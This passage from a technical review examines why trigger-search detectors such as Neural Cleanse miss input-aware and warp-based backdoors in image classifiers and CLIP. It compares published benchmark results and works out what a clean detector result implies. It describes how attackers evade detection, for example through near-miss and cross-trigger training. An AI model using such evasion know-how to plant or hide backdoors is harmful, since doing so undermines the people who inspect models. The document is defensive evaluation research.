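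The same team's WaNet results suggest that the second explanation is plausible. WaNet uses a single warp that is designed to be reusable. Models that were also trained on images with near-miss warps and correct labels passed Neural Cleanse, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 their anomaly indices were lower than those of clean models. Without that training, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoored models. Its pattern for "airplane" on CIFAR-10 shrank from a large shape like the clean model's to a few scattered points, and the patterns for other target classes and datasets also became sparser.

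The parallel is imperfect because a warp moves pixels, which no constant pattern can reproduce. WaNet could therefore pass Neural Cleanse for that reason instead. Still, the results show that training on near misses can remove small shared patterns even when the attacker's trigger works on every image. To separate the explanations, one could train a model with an ordinary fixed patch and add correctly labeled images with near-miss patches. This trigger would be reusable and fit the search's formula, so if Neural Cleanse fails because triggers cannot be reused across images, it should still catch this model.

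### What the argument leaves open

The argument rules out recovering the attacker's own trigger as a single pattern that works on all images. Nguyen and Tran make the stronger claim that no small pattern can activate the attack on all inputs, but their definition does not establish this.

*What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) defines a looser goal called functional recovery. The defender has a set of candidate changes to an image and a success threshold. A candidate counts as a functional trigger if it sends at least that share of images from outside the target class to the target, even if it doesn't resemble what the attacker planted. For Neural Cleanse, the candidates are constant patterns and the threshold is about 99%. Proving that the search must fail would therefore require showing that no small constant pattern meets the threshold. Nonreusability doesn't show this,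 because it excludes only the patterns that the generator produces, and a mask and pattern can take far more forms than that.

Searching for a single pattern can expose a backdoor even when the attacker's trigger varies between images. Neural Cleanse caught the CIFAR-10 model trained without cross-trigger images, although its triggers differed from image to image. Li and colleagues therefore also overstate the point when they argue that a recovered trigger is valid only if the attacker's trigger is the same for all images. The search can succeed with a pattern that isn't one of the attacker's triggers. In WaNet without near-miss training, the attacker's trigger was a warp, but a small constant pattern of scattered points also made the model predict the target class. An input-aware model could in principle have similar weaknesses, although training on cross-trigger images may remove many of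 them.

A method can detect a backdoor without recovering the original trigger, as Neural Cleanse did for two of the face models in its 2019 tests. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that earlier methods often identified the right class but recovered a trigger with little similarity to the real one.

The cross-trigger test can understate how well a single pattern can work, even among the generator's own triggers, because it measures how well a typical trigger transfers to a typical image, while a search looks for the best pattern it can find. In the toy model, suppose the images are more alike, so that each feature is +1 with probability 0.87 instead of 0.5. A trigger taken from a random image then fires on another random image about 13% of the time, so the cross-trigger score would be 87%, close to the real CIFAR-10 figure. But the pattern of eight +1s fires on 33% of images. That is still far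 short of 99%, but the gap between the typical trigger and the best one would matter more in a dataset of very similar images. Li and colleagues' celebrity faces, where noise made for one face worked on 98.1% of others, may be such a case.

In *Universal Soldier*, the most direct challenge to this view, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) trained 15 models with input-aware backdoors on CIFAR-10 and searched for a shared pattern using two methods. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models. Their own method, which computes a universal adversarial perturbation and then refines it, flagged the correct target class in all 15. At least in these models, a shared pattern could reveal the target class.

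This does not quite show that a shared pattern can replace the attacker's triggers. The method's first stage aims to send only 60% of the images to the target class, and the results for the input-aware models do not include a success rate for the final patterns. They also leave out cross-trigger accuracy, so it is unclear how reusable the triggers were. The method may have detected that images were unusually easy to push toward the target class, without finding a pattern that would meet Neural Cleanse's 99% requirement.

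The same experiment also gives reason to doubt that the search always ends at a large adversarial pattern. The masks that Neural Cleanse recovered had an average size of 0.0 on the input-aware models, compared with about 41 on clean ones. An empty mask leaves every image unchanged, so the search ended much as it does in the toy model. Such a mask could not have met the 99% requirement, so the implementation evidently kept candidates that failed it. Neural Cleanse would normally flag a single empty mask as suspiciously small, but it flagged no class, so the masks for the other classes had presumably shrunk to almost nothing too.

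## Is the random start at fault, or the single shared pattern?

Neural Cleanse usually starts from random values and always searches for one pattern that works on every image. Either the random start or the single pattern could explain why it misses input-aware backdoors. It may also miss them because the candidate trigger cannot adapt to the image it will cover. These explanations are often conflated, but they require different fixes.

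If the starting point is at fault, a good shared pattern exists, but the search begins too far away to find it. The defender should then repeat the search from other random values or find a better starting point.

If the shared pattern is at fault, changing the start won't help, because there is no shared pattern to find. The defender should instead let each image have its own pattern. The search should then work about as well as it does on a model whose trigger is a fixed patch.

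A different problem is that the candidate trigger doesn't depend on the image's content. Neural Cleanse uses images to score a candidate, but it applies the same mask and pattern to every image. Searching on a single image avoids this problem for that image, because the gradient depends on its content. But the resulting pattern may not work on other images, and a collection of unrelated patterns does not give the defender the attacker's rule. If this explanation is right, the defender needs to search for a function that turns an image into a trigger, like the 8-by-8 table in the eight-feature example.

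| Explanation | More random restarts | A better starting point | A separate search on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad start | Some succeed | Succeeds | Still depends on the start |
| One shared pattern | All fail | Fails | Succeeds about as often as with a fixed patch |
| No access to image content | All fail | Fails | Can succeed on that image, but the pattern fails on others |

### When the starting point matters

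A gradient search moves downhill on the loss, so it can stop at a local minimum, a pattern that no small change improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. The eight-feature example has only one minimum, so every start leads there. A real network's loss has many local minima, so two runs from different random starts can end at different patterns. Reese and colleagues note that trigger search often needs careful tuning to converge on a meaningful pattern.

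The random start matters most when the dip in the loss around a working trigger is narrow. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Gradient Shaping* that a gradient search needs more random starts to find a trigger that stops working when changed slightly.

Restarting helps only if some starts lead to a working pattern. Hwang and Seok prove a bound for a simpler procedure that draws candidate triggers at random and tests each on fresh images, without gradient steps. If 1% of the candidates work, 369 draws are enough to find one with 95% probability, given enough test images to score each draw reliably. If 0.01% work, 36,889 draws are enough. If none work, no number of draws is enough. The same reasoning applies to a gradient search if one counts the starts that lead to a working pattern instead of the candidates that work.

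### What a different formula gained

In 2022, Tao and colleagues showed that Neural Cleanse can fail to find a good shared pattern even when one exists. They plotted the loss around the best pattern along two random directions. The plot for Neural Cleanse showed the dips caused by its stamping formula, while the plot for their own method showed a smooth valley leading to the bottom.

Tao and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 model, looking for a pattern that would turn airplanes into dogs. Many of the mask values fell between 0 and 0.1, so the pattern barely changed those pixels, but the search needed these faint changes. One pattern altered 725 pixels and worked on 66% of the airplanes. When they removed its faintest changes, its success rate began to drop quickly at about 150 pixels.

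Their method replaces the mask with two numbers per pixel, one for brightening and one for darkening, and the formula makes it easy for the search to leave a pixel unchanged. For airplanes and dogs, it found a 39-pixel pattern that worked on 83% of the images. Over all pairs of classes, its patterns worked on an average of 78% of unseen images, compared with 66% for Neural Cleanse.

Ten runs on one pair of classes are not much evidence, but they suggest that restarting alone would not have solved the problem. The new formula changed the shape of the loss, and the search then found much smaller patterns.

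The gain on ordinary triggers was modest. When Tao and colleagues added their search to K-Arm and tested it on 300 models from the US intelligence programme's competition, some with polygon-shaped triggers, accuracy rose by two percentage points from nearly 90%.

The difference was larger for WaNet, the attack that bends the image. Tao and colleagues downloaded Nguyen and Tran's WaNet models for four datasets. Neural Cleanse gave these models anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, below the detection threshold of 2. The new search also used a single shared pattern, but its indices were between 2.25 and 3.15, so it detected every model. Tao and colleagues think the models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a constant pattern can reproduce.

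So WaNet succeeded against Neural Cleanse even though training on near-miss warps had left at least one small shared pattern in these models, which Neural Cleanse failed to find.

Tao and colleagues did not test input-aware backdoors. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' *Universal Soldier*, which also searches for a single shared pattern but begins from an informed starting point instead of a random one. It flagged the correct class in input-aware backdoored models that Neural Cleanse judged clean. However, it also used a looser success requirement than Neural Cleanse, so the experiment does not show whether the starting point made the difference.

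### Starting from a true trigger

Suppose a defender is given the attacker's trigger for one image and starts the search for a shared pattern from it. With a BadNets patch, the search would be almost over, because that trigger already works on nearly every image. The defender would only have to check whether a smaller pattern also works.

With an input-aware backdoor, starting the search from a real trigger barely helps, because a trigger made for one image rarely works on others. In Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 model, another image's trigger produced the target class at most about 12% of the time. The loss also moves the search away from that trigger. If the model gives the target class a probability q on some image, cross-entropy pushes that class's score up with a strength of 1 − q. In the earlier example of 100 images, suppose q is 0.99 on the 12 where the trigger works and 0.01 on the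 other 88. The total push is 0.12 from the 12 successes and 87.12 from the 88 failures, so the next step depends almost entirely on the images where the trigger fails.

Those pushes can point in different directions and partly cancel. In the eight-feature example, they move the search from a true trigger back to the all-zero pattern. In a real network, the search might instead stop at a local minimum near the true trigger, but a pattern that close to the trigger would probably still fail on most images.

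The same starting point would be excellent for a search on the image the trigger was made for, because it works there immediately. The choice of start can therefore matter a great deal once the defender stops searching for one pattern shared across images.

### Searching one image at a time

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, ran single-image searches on backdoored versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. They gave the search the target class. At each step, the search adjusts every pixel slightly to raise that class's probability, then pulls back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than a set limit, called the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel of brightness 100 must stay between 92 and 108.

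The table gives the percentage of images that the search moved to the target class. The Blend attack overlays a faint copy of one fixed picture, here Hello Kitty, on every image. TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 32/255 | TinyImageNet, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 16/255 | TinyImageNet, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
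| BadNets | 98.18 | 99.73 | 99.89 | 34.49 | 73.22 | 93.20 |
| Blend | 96.99 | 99.09 | 99.67 | 91.50 | 95.74 | 98.08 |
| WaNet | 99.07 | 99.96 | 100.0 | 50.56 | 83.37 | 96.36 |
| Input-aware | 22.34 | 64.13 | 93.63 | 10.70 | 32.52 | 68.80 |

Dropping the shared pattern helps only in part. If that pattern were the only obstacle, the input-aware row would look like the others, but it has the lowest figure in every column. The gap is widest on CIFAR-10 at the smallest budget. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the search at 8/255 succeeded on 7.14% of images for the input-aware backdoor and 75.19% for BadNets.

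The search may not have used the backdoors at all, so the high and low figures may not show which backdoors it found and which it missed. It could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or 8 brightness levels. The BadNets trigger in these models was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, and turning a dark pixel white takes far more than 8 levels, so the search must have found something else. The input-aware triggers were also large, and the search almost certainly could not reproduce them either. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two images are identical, clean CIFAR-10 images and their input-aware versions scored 0.014, compared with 0.942 for BadNets.

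Abad and colleagues themselves warn that a high success rate does not prove that the search used the backdoor. The search might turn a cat into a dog through the backdoor, or by adding features that the model ordinarily associates with dogs. Their WaNet results give this warning some support, because in their CIFAR-10 model with 10% of the training images poisoned, the attacker's own warp worked only 60.29% of the time, far less often than the search did.

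The natural check is to run the same search on clean models. Abad and colleagues report the clean models' accuracy and how often the attackers' triggers fool them, but not how often this search does. Large budgets are known to be able to push clean models to a chosen class too. As a rough guide to how easy this can be, a single pattern shared by a whole class of images moved 78% of them on average in Tao and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model. It is easier to find a pattern that moves just one image, but Tao and colleagues let a few pixels change by any amount, while Abad and colleagues limited how much every pixel could change.

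So the figures near 98% may be what an ordinary network would give. If so, the 22% is the unusual result, and would mean that the input-aware model is harder than a clean one to push towards the target class with small changes.

One possible reason is that cross-trigger training may teach the model to reject patterns that only resemble a working trigger. This is an inference that Abad and colleagues did not test. A search from the clean image would then get little reward until it was very close to an exact match. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect for fixed triggers, where models trained on correctly labelled near misses responded to a narrower range of patterns.

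One difficulty with this explanation is that Abad and colleagues describe a trigger generator trained jointly with the classifier but do not mention borrowed triggers. If they left out images with borrowed triggers, the size of the triggers might explain the result better, because a model that learns to associate the target class with large changes may not learn to react to small ones. It would help to train two otherwise identical models, one with borrowed triggers and one without, and run the single-image search on both.

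### SmoothInv and the return of reusability

A search on one image can't use other images to filter out ordinary adversarial perturbations. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) addresses this problem with SmoothInv, which changes the model's output instead of adding more images.

SmoothInv makes 40 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's class probabilities over them. In one version, a separate network removes some of the noise before the model classifies the copies. Fragile adversarial perturbations tend to stop working under noise, but a robust trigger still works. The gradient of the averaged output is therefore more likely to point towards features that the model strongly associates with the class, including the trigger.

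The search starts with no change to the image, rather than a random change, and then takes 400 steps that raise the averaged probability of the target class. It has a fixed limit on the total change, but no mask or penalty on size. The random values are in the smoothing.

Sun and Kolter searched for a trigger from one image, added the resulting pattern to other images, and averaged the success rates over ten starting images. They tested four backdoored models, all with patch triggers, ranging from a polygon to a single pixel. Neural Cleanse, given only one image, produced patterns that worked 0 to 16% of the time, depending on the model. Tao and colleagues' method reached 11 to 43%, and an ordinary gradient search without smoothing reached 36 to 85%. SmoothInv without the noise-removing network reached 88% or more on all four models.

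The choice of starting image mattered somewhat but was not decisive. For a model whose trigger was nine pixels in the top left corner, patterns made from two photographs with busy detail in that corner worked 82% and 75% of the time, while patterns made from all-white and all-black images worked every time.

These results show that one image can be enough to find a reusable trigger, but input-aware triggers are not reusable. Neural Cleanse identifies the target class by the size of its pattern. SmoothInv gives every class the same size limit, so its last step instead flags a class if the pattern made from one image also works on others. Even if SmoothInv recovered an input-aware trigger exactly, the trigger would fail on most other images, and this test would probably reject it.

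Sun and Kolter did not test an input-aware backdoor, but they say that SmoothInv does not generalise to more advanced backdoors, such as warps, faint adaptive perturbations and photo filters. They suspect that a limit on the total change suits only patches. For photo filters, they suggest searching for a transformation computed by a neural network.

### How the three explanations fare

The random start does not explain why Neural Cleanse fails to recover an input-aware trigger, because even the attacker's own trigger would be a poor start for a search for one shared pattern. The start may still help explain why the detector misses the target class, since Xu and colleagues found that class using a shared pattern. Nobody in these experiments changed only the start, so how much it contributes is unknown. The newer detector DISTIL also starts from random noise.

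The search cannot return the attacker's triggers mainly because it looks for one pattern shared across images. Searching on a single image removes that constraint, but this is not enough to expose the backdoor, because the single-image search does worst on input-aware models at small budgets, and its successes at large budgets may be ordinary adversarial perturbations.

The explanation that a single shared pattern lacks image content has the strongest argument but the least direct evidence. It explains why a pattern can be the correct trigger for one image and fail SmoothInv's test on the next. However, none of these experiments tried the fix it implies, which is to search for a rule that computes a trigger from each image.

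## How do detectors built on this search do in tests, and what does a clean result mean?

Nguyen and Tran tested Neural Cleanse on models they had built to evade it, and Xu and colleagues compared it with their own method on 15 input-aware models. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *DISTIL* (ICCV 2025), testing twelve detectors against eleven attacks. The paper's main purpose was to introduce their own detector, also called DISTIL.

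### The BackdoorBench comparison

The backdoored models came from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that collects many attacks and defences. They include ResNet and VGG networks and newer designs such as vision transformers. BackdoorBench had only one clean model per architecture, so Mirzaei and colleagues tested 100 clean models alongside the backdoored ones.

The table shows detection accuracy in percent for the BadNets patch and the input-aware backdoor. "Topological prior" is the method of Hu and colleagues, which favours connected shapes.

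| Detector | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-10, input-aware | GTSRB, BadNets | GTSRB, input-aware | TinyImageNet, BadNets | TinyImageNet, input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 76.4 | 58.1 | 75.6 | 51.9 | 76.7 | 58.2 |
| ABS | 73.5 | 53.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 73.8 | 60.0 |
| Pixel | 74.0 | 56.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Topological prior | 75.6 | 49.7 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 67.8 | 42.3 |
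| K-Arm | 75.7 | 58.1 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 |
| SmoothInv | 86.3 | 69.7 | 86.7 | 69.8 | 84.9 | 66.4 |
| UNICORN | 82.9 | 73.1 | 83.4 | 73.2 | 82.3 | 66.2 |
| BTI-DBF | 84.0 | 79.2 | 85.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| DISTIL | 94.9 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 90.2 |

Neural Cleanse loses 18 to 24 points when the trigger depends on the image, and the topological prior loses 21 to 26. UNICORN and BTI-DBF, which let the candidate trigger vary with the image, lose less on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. These results fit the argument that searching for one shared pattern misses triggers that depend on the image. DISTIL fits the argument less well because it loses less than two points, even though it adds each pattern from its image generator unchanged to many images.

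ABS is another exception. On GTSRB it scores 67.2% on BadNets and 66.7% on the input-aware backdoor, the latter being its third-highest score among the eleven attacks on that dataset. The paper offers no explanation. The gap is so small partly because ABS does poorly even on the GTSRB patches.

A score of 58% is hard to judge because the paper doesn't say how many backdoored models it tested for each attack, and the score from guessing depends on that number. If half the models have a backdoor, calling every model clean scores 50%. The paper's separate results on naming the target class are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 backdoored models per attack. With 20 backdoored models and 100 clean ones, calling every model clean would score 83%, more than Neural Cleanse scored on any attack.

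There is also some doubt about what the scores measure. The supplement to *DISTIL* defines accuracy as the share of correct verdicts. But for a different set of models, from the US intelligence programme's competition, the main paper labels six DISTIL scores as accuracies, while the supplement labels the same six as areas under the ROC curve. That area is the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% whatever the mix of models. If the BackdoorBench scores are also areas, 50% is the right baseline, but the scores do not show how many clean models a defender would reject at a given threshold.

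Mirzaei and colleagues ran their rivals' methods themselves. They tuned DISTIL on training models from the competition, and its scores on the six rounds fell by 2.5 to 7.1 points when they used fixed settings instead. A gap of a few points between two methods could therefore come from tuning. Tuning is much less likely to explain the 35-point gap between Neural Cleanse and DISTIL on input-aware CIFAR-10 models.

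### Fixed triggers can score just as low

Neural Cleanse does as badly on some attacks that use the same trigger for every image. On CIFAR-10, it scores 52.0% on SIG, which adds a fixed wave pattern to the whole image, and 52.5% on TrojanNN, which uses a fixed mark designed to excite chosen neurons. Both scores are below its 58.1% on the input-aware backdoor. On TinyImageNet, its score on the input-aware backdoor is its third best across the eleven attacks and is higher than its score on Blend, which mixes the same picture into every image.

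The TrojanNN result is odd because Neural Cleanse caught both of the face models that used this attack in its original 2019 tests. K-Arm, which also looks for one shared pattern but allocates its search steps differently, scores 82.7% on TrojanNN. So the TrojanNN models do contain a shared pattern that a search can find, but Neural Cleanse mostly misses it. On the input-aware CIFAR-10 models, K-Arm and Neural Cleanse both score 58.1%. Allocating the search steps better greatly improved detection of the fixed trigger but didn't help with the changing one, as we would expect if the input-aware models had no good shared pattern.

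But MM-BD and TRODO, which judge a model without reconstructing a trigger, also score about 15 points lower on CIFAR-10 against the input-aware backdoor than against BadNets. Input-aware models seem harder to detect in general, so it would be wrong to attribute all of Neural Cleanse's drop to its search for a shared pattern.

Detection scores also fall over the rounds of the competition, although its triggers are polygons and photo filters. Neural Cleanse drops from 75.1% in the opening round to 52.9% in round 11, and K-Arm drops from 91.3% to 61.7%. Between those rounds, the organisers added more classes, models trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and triggers that work only in a certain place or on a certain colour.

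*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports failures even against simple attacks. The triggers were fixed patches covering 3.5% of the image, well within what Neural Cleanse should handle. One of the failures follows from how the anomaly index is calculated. If a model has two classes, with mask sizes of 10 and 70, the median is 40 and each size is 30 away from it. The median distance is therefore also 30, and both classes get an index of 30 / (1.4826 × 30), or 0.67. The 30 cancels, so any two different sizes give the same result. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class model, because the index never reaches the threshold of 2.

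They also trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large networks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, making eight pairs. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one pair. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five. The test is small, but the attack success rate was above 99% in every backdoored model, so weak backdoors don't explain the failures.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes how Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum and miss a patch, and how it can also find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody attacked.

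### Why papers disagree about the same detector

*BAN* (2024), which introduces a detector that disturbs a model's neurons, reports how many clean and how many backdoored models were flagged. It trained 20 CIFAR-10 models for each attack on each of three architectures. The table adds up the three architectures, so every figure is out of 60. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on the pattern, and FeatureRE is a search that uses feature space, the values in a network's inner layers. The BTI-DBF row is for a version that *BAN* repaired.

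| Detector | Clean models flagged | BadNets models flagged | Input-aware models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| TABOR | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 37 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 44 |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | 9 | 53 | 54 |

Neural Cleanse also flagged none of 20 input-aware models on GTSRB. The gap between BadNets and input-aware backdoors is much larger here than in the BackdoorBench comparison. On an even mix of clean and backdoored models, these counts would give Neural Cleanse an accuracy of 97% on BadNets and 50% on input-aware backdoors, compared with the 76.4% and 58.1% that Mirzaei and colleagues report.

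The two papers used different architectures, different clean models and probably different code for Neural Cleanse, and any of these could change the BadNets figure by 20 points. Qiu and colleagues' results show how much the architecture alone can matter.

The input-aware results may be easier to reconcile. Mirzaei and colleagues also tested whether each search could identify the target class in GTSRB models, and Neural Cleanse identified it correctly for 30% of the input-aware ones. Guessing among 43 classes would be right about 2% of the time. Identifying the target only requires picking the most suspicious class, even if that class isn't suspicious enough to reject the model. Neural Cleanse may therefore often find a slightly smaller mask for the target class than for the others while the anomaly index stays below 2. That would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that a shared pattern can reveal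 the target class of an input-aware model, but nobody has published the mask sizes needed to check this.

The two papers' results for BTI-DBF differ even on which attack is easier to detect. In the *BAN* tests, the original version flagged 19 of 20 input-aware ResNet-18 models but only 5 of 20 BadNets models, whereas Mirzaei and colleagues found it better on BadNets. *BAN* traces the weakness to a missing penalty in the loss. With the penalty added, the method flagged 18 of the 20 BadNets models.

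They also had to adjust other rival detectors. UNICORN's default settings produced patterns strong enough to mislead any model, so it flagged every clean model too. FeatureRE's defaults failed even on BadNets. A published score therefore applies to one configuration of a detector, often chosen by people presenting a competing method. Even after the adjustment, UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models, which readers couldn't tell from its success on input-aware backdoors alone.

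The newest large benchmark, from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), has 5,124 backdoored and 382 clean models. Yu and colleagues compared their own detector with others on a smaller set of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, and they also report the two error rates separately. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 52.78% of the backdoored models and 18.18% of the clean ones. With equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, those rates would give an accuracy of about 67%, close to the 62% that Neural Cleanse averages over the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks in the BackdoorBench comparison. Yu and colleagues pooled ten attacks, including the input-aware one, so it is unclear from their figures how many input-aware models Neural Cleanse caught. They note that it did well on BadNets and poorly on more complex attacks.

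Across all four datasets, Neural Cleanse flagged 13.81% of the clean models. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 45.33% for Neural Cleanse, but its rates for the separate datasets imply an overall rate of 58.3%.

Neural Cleanse would probably do worse in a real inspection than it did in these tests. Yu and colleagues reset its threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset, using separate models they knew to be clean or backdoored. A full search took over an hour per GTSRB model and more than a day per TinyImageNet model, so on those datasets they checked only the supposed target class, which a defender would not know.

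### CLIP-Inspector, a current detector with one pattern per class

Researchers are still building detectors that start from random values and look for one shared pattern. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) presents one for CLIP, a model that turns images and short texts into lists of numbers and picks the class whose description best matches the image. A company can adapt CLIP to its own classes by prompt tuning, which trains a small extra network to adjust the class descriptions for each image and leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged. If the company hires someone else to do this, that person can put a backdoor in the small network.

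CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern for each of 50 candidate classes. It starts every pixel of the pattern at a random value, drawn uniformly between −4/255 and 4/255, and adds the same pattern to 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes. It then takes about 32 gradient steps. Each step adjusts the pattern to raise the candidate class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class, and no pixel may change by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels.

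Unlike Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector keeps the size limit fixed and compares how well the patterns work. For each class, it measures how many new images the pattern moves to that class and how low the loss was during the search. It flags the model if one class's combined score on these measures is more than two standard deviations above the average.

Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. It judged 47 correctly, flagging 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. A program that flagged every model would have been correct on 40. The test included only ten clean models, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from below 1% to about 45%.

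Three of the four attacks add one fixed pattern to every image. The fourth, WaNet, warps the image, so it has no fixed pattern of its own. CLIP-Inspector still found WaNet's target class in 8 of 10 models. It flagged a ninth model as backdoored but picked the wrong class, which counts as a success in the total of 47. Tao and colleagues' search also found shared patterns in ordinary classifiers with a WaNet backdoor.

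Neural Cleanse, which Jindal and colleagues adapted to CLIP, did no better than guessing. It found the target class in only 3 of the 30 models with a fixed pattern. Its penalty favours large changes to a few pixels, whereas two of these attacks change every pixel a little. This mismatch made Neural Cleanse miss triggers even though they were the same on every image.

*CLIP-Inspector* also tests its detector against an attack designed to defeat it. The attack plants an ordinary fixed pattern, then trains the model further on correctly labeled images carrying slightly altered copies of that pattern. The trigger stays reusable, so this comes close to testing the effect of near-miss training on its own. CLIP-Inspector found the backdoor in 8 of 10 models, compared with 9 of 10 before the extra training. The extra training also reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%, according to the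 paper's supplement. The patterns the search recovered worked on about 70% of images on average. On this evidence, near-miss training alone does not hide a shared trigger well, at least from this search and in this kind of model.

Jindal and colleagues did not test an input-aware backdoor, so the 47 correct verdicts are not evidence about that kind of attack. WaNet is a poor substitute because the attacker designs its warp to work on every image. CLIP-Inspector might still detect that one class is unusually easy to reach, as Xu and colleagues' method did, but this would need to be tested.

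### What a clean result is worth

The probability that a model has a backdoor despite a clean result depends on how often the detector catches backdoored models, how often it flags clean ones, and how common backdoors are among models of that kind. Nobody knows how common they are, so the calculation below assumes that 100 in every 1,000 models have one.

| Out of 1,000 models | Catches 30%, with 14% false alarms | Catches 93%, with 7% false alarms |
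|---|---|---|
| Backdoored and flagged | 30 | 93 |
| Backdoored and passed | 70 | 7 |
| Clean and flagged | 126 | 63 |
| Clean and passed | 774 | 837 |
| Share of passed models with a backdoor | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Share of flagged models with a backdoor | 19% | 60% |

These detection and false-alarm rates are assumptions, chosen to give accuracies of 58% and 93% on an even mix of clean and backdoored models, matching the scores of Neural Cleanse and DISTIL on input-aware CIFAR-10 models. The 14% false-alarm rate is close to the one Yu and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse.

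A clean result from the weaker detector lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor only slightly, from 10% to 8.3%. A clean result from the stronger one lowers it to 0.8%, though two in five of the models it flags have no backdoor.

Detectors with different error rates can have the same accuracy. A detector that catches 16% of backdoored models with no false alarms would score 58% on an even mix of clean and backdoored models, and so would one that catches 66% but flags half the clean models. If 10% of models are backdoored, a model that passes the first detector would still have an 8.5% chance of having a backdoor, and one that passes the second would have a 7.0% chance. These results are about equally useless to a defender deciding whether to install a model, but the second detector would also lead her to reject many clean models.

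The general rule is easiest to write with odds, the number of backdoored models for each clean one:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (share of backdoored models passed) / (share of clean models passed)

The multiplier is 0.70 / 0.86, or 0.81, for the weaker detector and 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, for the stronger one. It stays the same whatever the starting odds, so a defender can apply it to her own estimate. If 1% of models have a backdoor, a clean result from the weaker detector leaves a 0.8% chance of one, and that figure is low almost entirely because the starting chance was low. If half of models have a backdoor, the same result leaves a 45% chance.

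In the *BAN* tests, Neural Cleanse labeled all 60 models with input-aware backdoors as clean, along with all 60 clean models. At those rates, a clean result doesn't change the probability that a model has an input-aware backdoor.

A single detection rate is also misleading when the defender faces several kinds of attack. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are backdoored, half with patches and half with input-aware triggers, and the detector performs as Neural Cleanse did in the *BAN* tests, flagging 56 in 60 of the patch models, none of the input-aware ones and no clean models. About 3 patch models and all 50 input-aware ones pass, along with the 900 clean models. The chance that a model has a backdoor falls from 10% before the test to 5.6% if it passes, but 94% of the remaining backdoors are input-aware. An attacker who knows which detector the defender uses will choose the kind it misses, so the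 average detection rate doesn't show how well the detector works against that attacker.

A second clean result from a similar detector may add nothing. If clean results from two detectors each multiplied the odds of a backdoor by 0.81, and the detectors made their errors independently, the two results together would lower a 10% chance of a backdoor to about 6.8%. But Neural Cleanse and TABOR both judged every input-aware model clean in the *BAN* tests, so a defender who ran TABOR after Neural Cleanse would have learned nothing more about that attack. To learn more, she needs a detector that fails on different models.

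### What a detector's report should state

Qiu and colleagues warn that a verdict of "backdoor-free" does not show that a model is clean, even of the kind of trigger the detector was designed to find. A clean result applies only to the search that was run, so an accurate report for Neural Cleanse would be something like: "For each of the 43 classes, we searched for one mask and pattern that sends at least 99% of 500 clean images to that class. No class had an anomaly index above 2." The person who receives the model can then see that the search did not cover triggers computed from each image.

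The report should give the detection rate for each attack separately, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and the number of models behind each rate. It should describe how the tester chose that threshold, because a defender with one unknown model cannot retune it on hundreds of labelled ones as Yu and colleagues did. The test models should resemble the model under inspection in architecture, number of classes and type of data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* warns that a technique that works for image recognition often fails for language processing, and Qiu and colleagues found that using a deeper image classifier was enough to cause failures.

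For input-aware backdoors, the report also needs the accuracy on the cross-trigger test. Neural Cleanse easily caught the model that Nguyen and Tran trained without borrowed triggers. A tester who used such models by mistake would report a high detection rate for "input-aware" backdoors, but that rate would not apply to the strict kind.

Recording the size and success rate of the best pattern for every class would take almost no extra computation, since the search already produces them. The only trace of an input-aware backdoor in this kind of search may be a mask that is somewhat smaller than the rest but not small enough to cross the threshold, and reporting only "clean" omits it.

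## Which searches let the trigger change with the image?

Neural Cleanse stamps the same mask and pattern on every image. A search can instead look for a function that takes an image and returns a changed version, so that each image gets its own trigger. But there are far more functions than patterns, and most of the functions that send images to a given class have nothing to do with a backdoor. Researchers have mostly narrowed the search by looking at what happens inside the model.

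### A constant behind the changing pixels

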